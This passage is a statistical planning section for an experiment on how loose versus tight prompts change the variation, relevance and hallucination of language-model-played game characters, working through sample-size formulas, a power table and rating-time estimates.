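Characters differ, so the sample size depends mainly on the number of characters rather than the number of answers. For each one, the researcher calculates the change from the loose to the tight prompt. If d is the interaction divided by the standard deviation of these changes, the approximate number of characters needed per role is:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

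For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, z₂ is 0.84. For one test at the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. A simple correction for three tests, one each for variation, relevance and hallucination, raises z₁ to 2.39.

| Interaction, in standard deviations | Characters per role, one score | Characters per role, three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 84 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 233 |

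The detective game gives a rough idea of the likely effect. If its published suspect figures belong to Mark, he lost about 0.25 points more than the Interviewer on relevance and 0.15 more on variation. If the standard deviation of characters' changes is 0.5 points, these differences are 0.5 and 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment would then need 84 characters per role to detect the difference in relevance and 233 to detect the difference in variation. The standard deviation is a guess, so a pilot study with about 20 characters should estimate it first.

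Using the same characters with every prompt removes some of the noise. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested models as survey respondents, ran the same 100 simulated people through every condition, so it could detect differences of 0.48 standard deviations after correcting for 666 comparisons. Detecting an interaction between roles takes four times as many characters as detecting an average effect of the same size across both roles, because the interaction compares two separate groups of characters.

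With 84 characters per role, the design produces 40,320 answers. If two people rate each answer and each spends 20 seconds on it, the rating takes about 450 hours in total. Collecting more answers from fewer characters would reduce random noise in each character's scores, but it wouldn't show whether the result applies to other quest-givers and suspects.

The results could also show that tight prompts remove only errors. In that case, variation would fall across all answers but stay the same among the valid ones.
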